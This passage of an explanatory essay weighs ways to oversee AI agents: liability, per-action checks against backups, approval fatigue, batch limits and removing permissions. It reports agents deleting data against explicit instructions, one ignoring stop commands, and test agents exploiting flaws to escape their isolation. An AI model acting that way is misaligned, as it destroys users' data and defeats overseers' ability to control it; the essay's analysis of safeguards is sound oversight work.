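- **Ability to pay.** A firm with $1 million has too little reason to guard against an accident that would cost $50 million, because it can't lose more than it owns.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability is a weak threat if victims can't tell who harmed them, or discover the harm only years later.
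- **Administrative cost.** Courts are needed only when harm has led to a dispute, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful firms as well as careless ones.

He thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, that the other two factors favour regulation, and that society should often combine them.

Good records mainly reduce the chance that whoever is responsible for harm escapes liability. On 16 July Hugging Face had nobody to hold responsible, but five days later it had someone. A bankrupt firm still can't pay, even if the log is perfect. Records also don't give the agent itself a reason to be careful, since it has no money to lose, so liability has to work through the companies that train and run agents.

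Lemkin's case was suited to a remedy after the event. He knew at once whose agent had deleted the data, he got the data back, and Replit could afford a refund. The attack on Hugging Face was less suited to one, because compensating a company for lost secrets doesn't make them secret again.

### When a check is worth its cost

A company that runs an agent faces a similar choice. It can check actions before the agent takes them, or keep records and backups and put things right afterwards. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong (a probability of 0.002) and each wrong action costs $50,000. A check costs $2 per action and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. It also blocks 5 per cent of the right ones, at a cost of $20 each. Per action, the check

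- saves 0.002 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $60
- costs $2 + 0.998 × 0.05 × $20, or about $3.

The company should use the check if it has no other protection. But if it can recover 98 per cent of the loss from backups, a wrong action costs only $1,000, and the check saves 0.002 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $1.20, which is less than the check costs.

| Protection | Expected loss per action | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
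| None | $100.00 | $0 | $100.00 |
| Check only | $40.00 | $3 | $43.00 |
| Record and restore only | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Both | $0.80 | $3 | $3.80 |

The totals leave out the cost of keeping the backups. If that cost exceeded $41 per action, the check alone would be cheaper. With these numbers, the check is not worth adding if the company can restore more than about 95 per cent of the loss.

That share depends on people as well as on software. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but he might have lost it if he had believed the agent. Backups also expire. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database, for seven days by default, and a customer can restore the database to any second in that period. If one wrong deletion in ten went unnoticed until the history had expired, the company would recover on average only 0.9 × 98, or about 88 per cent, of its losses. The check would then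 save about $7 per action and would again be worth its $3 cost.

For an action like publishing private data, there may be nothing to restore, so the company should compare the check's cost with the full $60. The check also saves less when errors are rare. If only one action in 50,000 were wrong, it would save 60 cents per action, even with no backups. A company therefore does better to check the few kinds of action that are both risky and hard to reverse than to check everything an agent does.

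### Delay, false alarms and approval by habit

Checking every action can take more time than a person has, which a calculation in money alone leaves out. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends a minute checking each, reviewing one day's work takes almost 17 hours. Hugging Face's attackers took thousands of actions in a weekend, too many for a person to check one by one as they happened.

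Most of the actions a check blocks may also be harmless. Out of 10,000 actions in the example, 20 are wrong, and the check stops 12 of them. It also stops 499 of the 9,980 that are right. About 98 per cent of its blocks are therefore mistaken, and a reviewer who notices this may start approving blocked actions without examining them.

OpenAI switched off safeguards during ExploitGym because they would have stopped the models from doing what the test was meant to measure. It later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, giving models the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and by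 then knew what to look for.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. It warned that people who see many requests stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because nobody knows how many requests should have been refused. The same is true of the magistrates who approved search warrants within minutes.

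A month earlier, Anthropic had also reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This is sensible when they can restore the files, but it relies on them noticing a mistake in time and on the agent stopping when told.

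A poor check can still be worthwhile when a mistake is very costly. In the example without backups, the check would pay for itself by catching only about 3 per cent of the wrong actions. But the company still shouldn't assume an approved action is safe.

### Steps, batches and permissions

Approving every step has another weakness, even if the reviewer reads each request carefully. Suppose an agent that is tidying a customer list asks 47 times to delete 25 records that look like duplicates. Each request seems reasonable, so the user approves it. By the end she has approved deleting 1,175 customers, which she would have refused if the agent had asked at the start. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that many failures of AI agents have this form, because users have a result in mind but the software requests approval for single operations.

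Huang uses the Replit deletion as an example, but it only partly fits the argument. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, rather than approving a series of harmless-looking steps, and nothing in the software enforced his instruction.

The user could instead approve a batch with a limit on the total, such as "merge up to 30 duplicates and delete nothing else". She would make one decision instead of 47, and she could see its full size beforehand. If the agent reached the limit, the software would stop it and she would have to decide again. The limit would not catch a bad merge among the 30, and she may approve a long list without opening it. She also has to know roughly what result she wants, which is hard in exploratory work. Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind to delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome, but this would rule out much of what people want from agents.

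The limit has to be part of the software that carries out the actions, because one that exists only in the conversation may not last. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her permission. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to shut the program down.

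Removing the dangerous permission removes the need for approval, so nobody has to read requests or stay alert. Lemkin's eleven warnings were text that the model could fail to follow. According to Replit's documentation, changes to the development database under the new arrangement don't directly alter live data, whether or not the model follows its instructions. However, the agent also can't repair live data when necessary, so somebody else must keep that permission and use it carefully.

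OpenAI had tried to remove permissions too. Its agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they found flaws in the software that kept them apart. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others. If each of two barriers failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were unrelated, both would fail only once in 10,000. Agents that can try thousands of times and tell one another what worked will get past both more often than that. OpenAI therefore also needs people who read the alerts and have the authority to stop a test while the agents are still inside.
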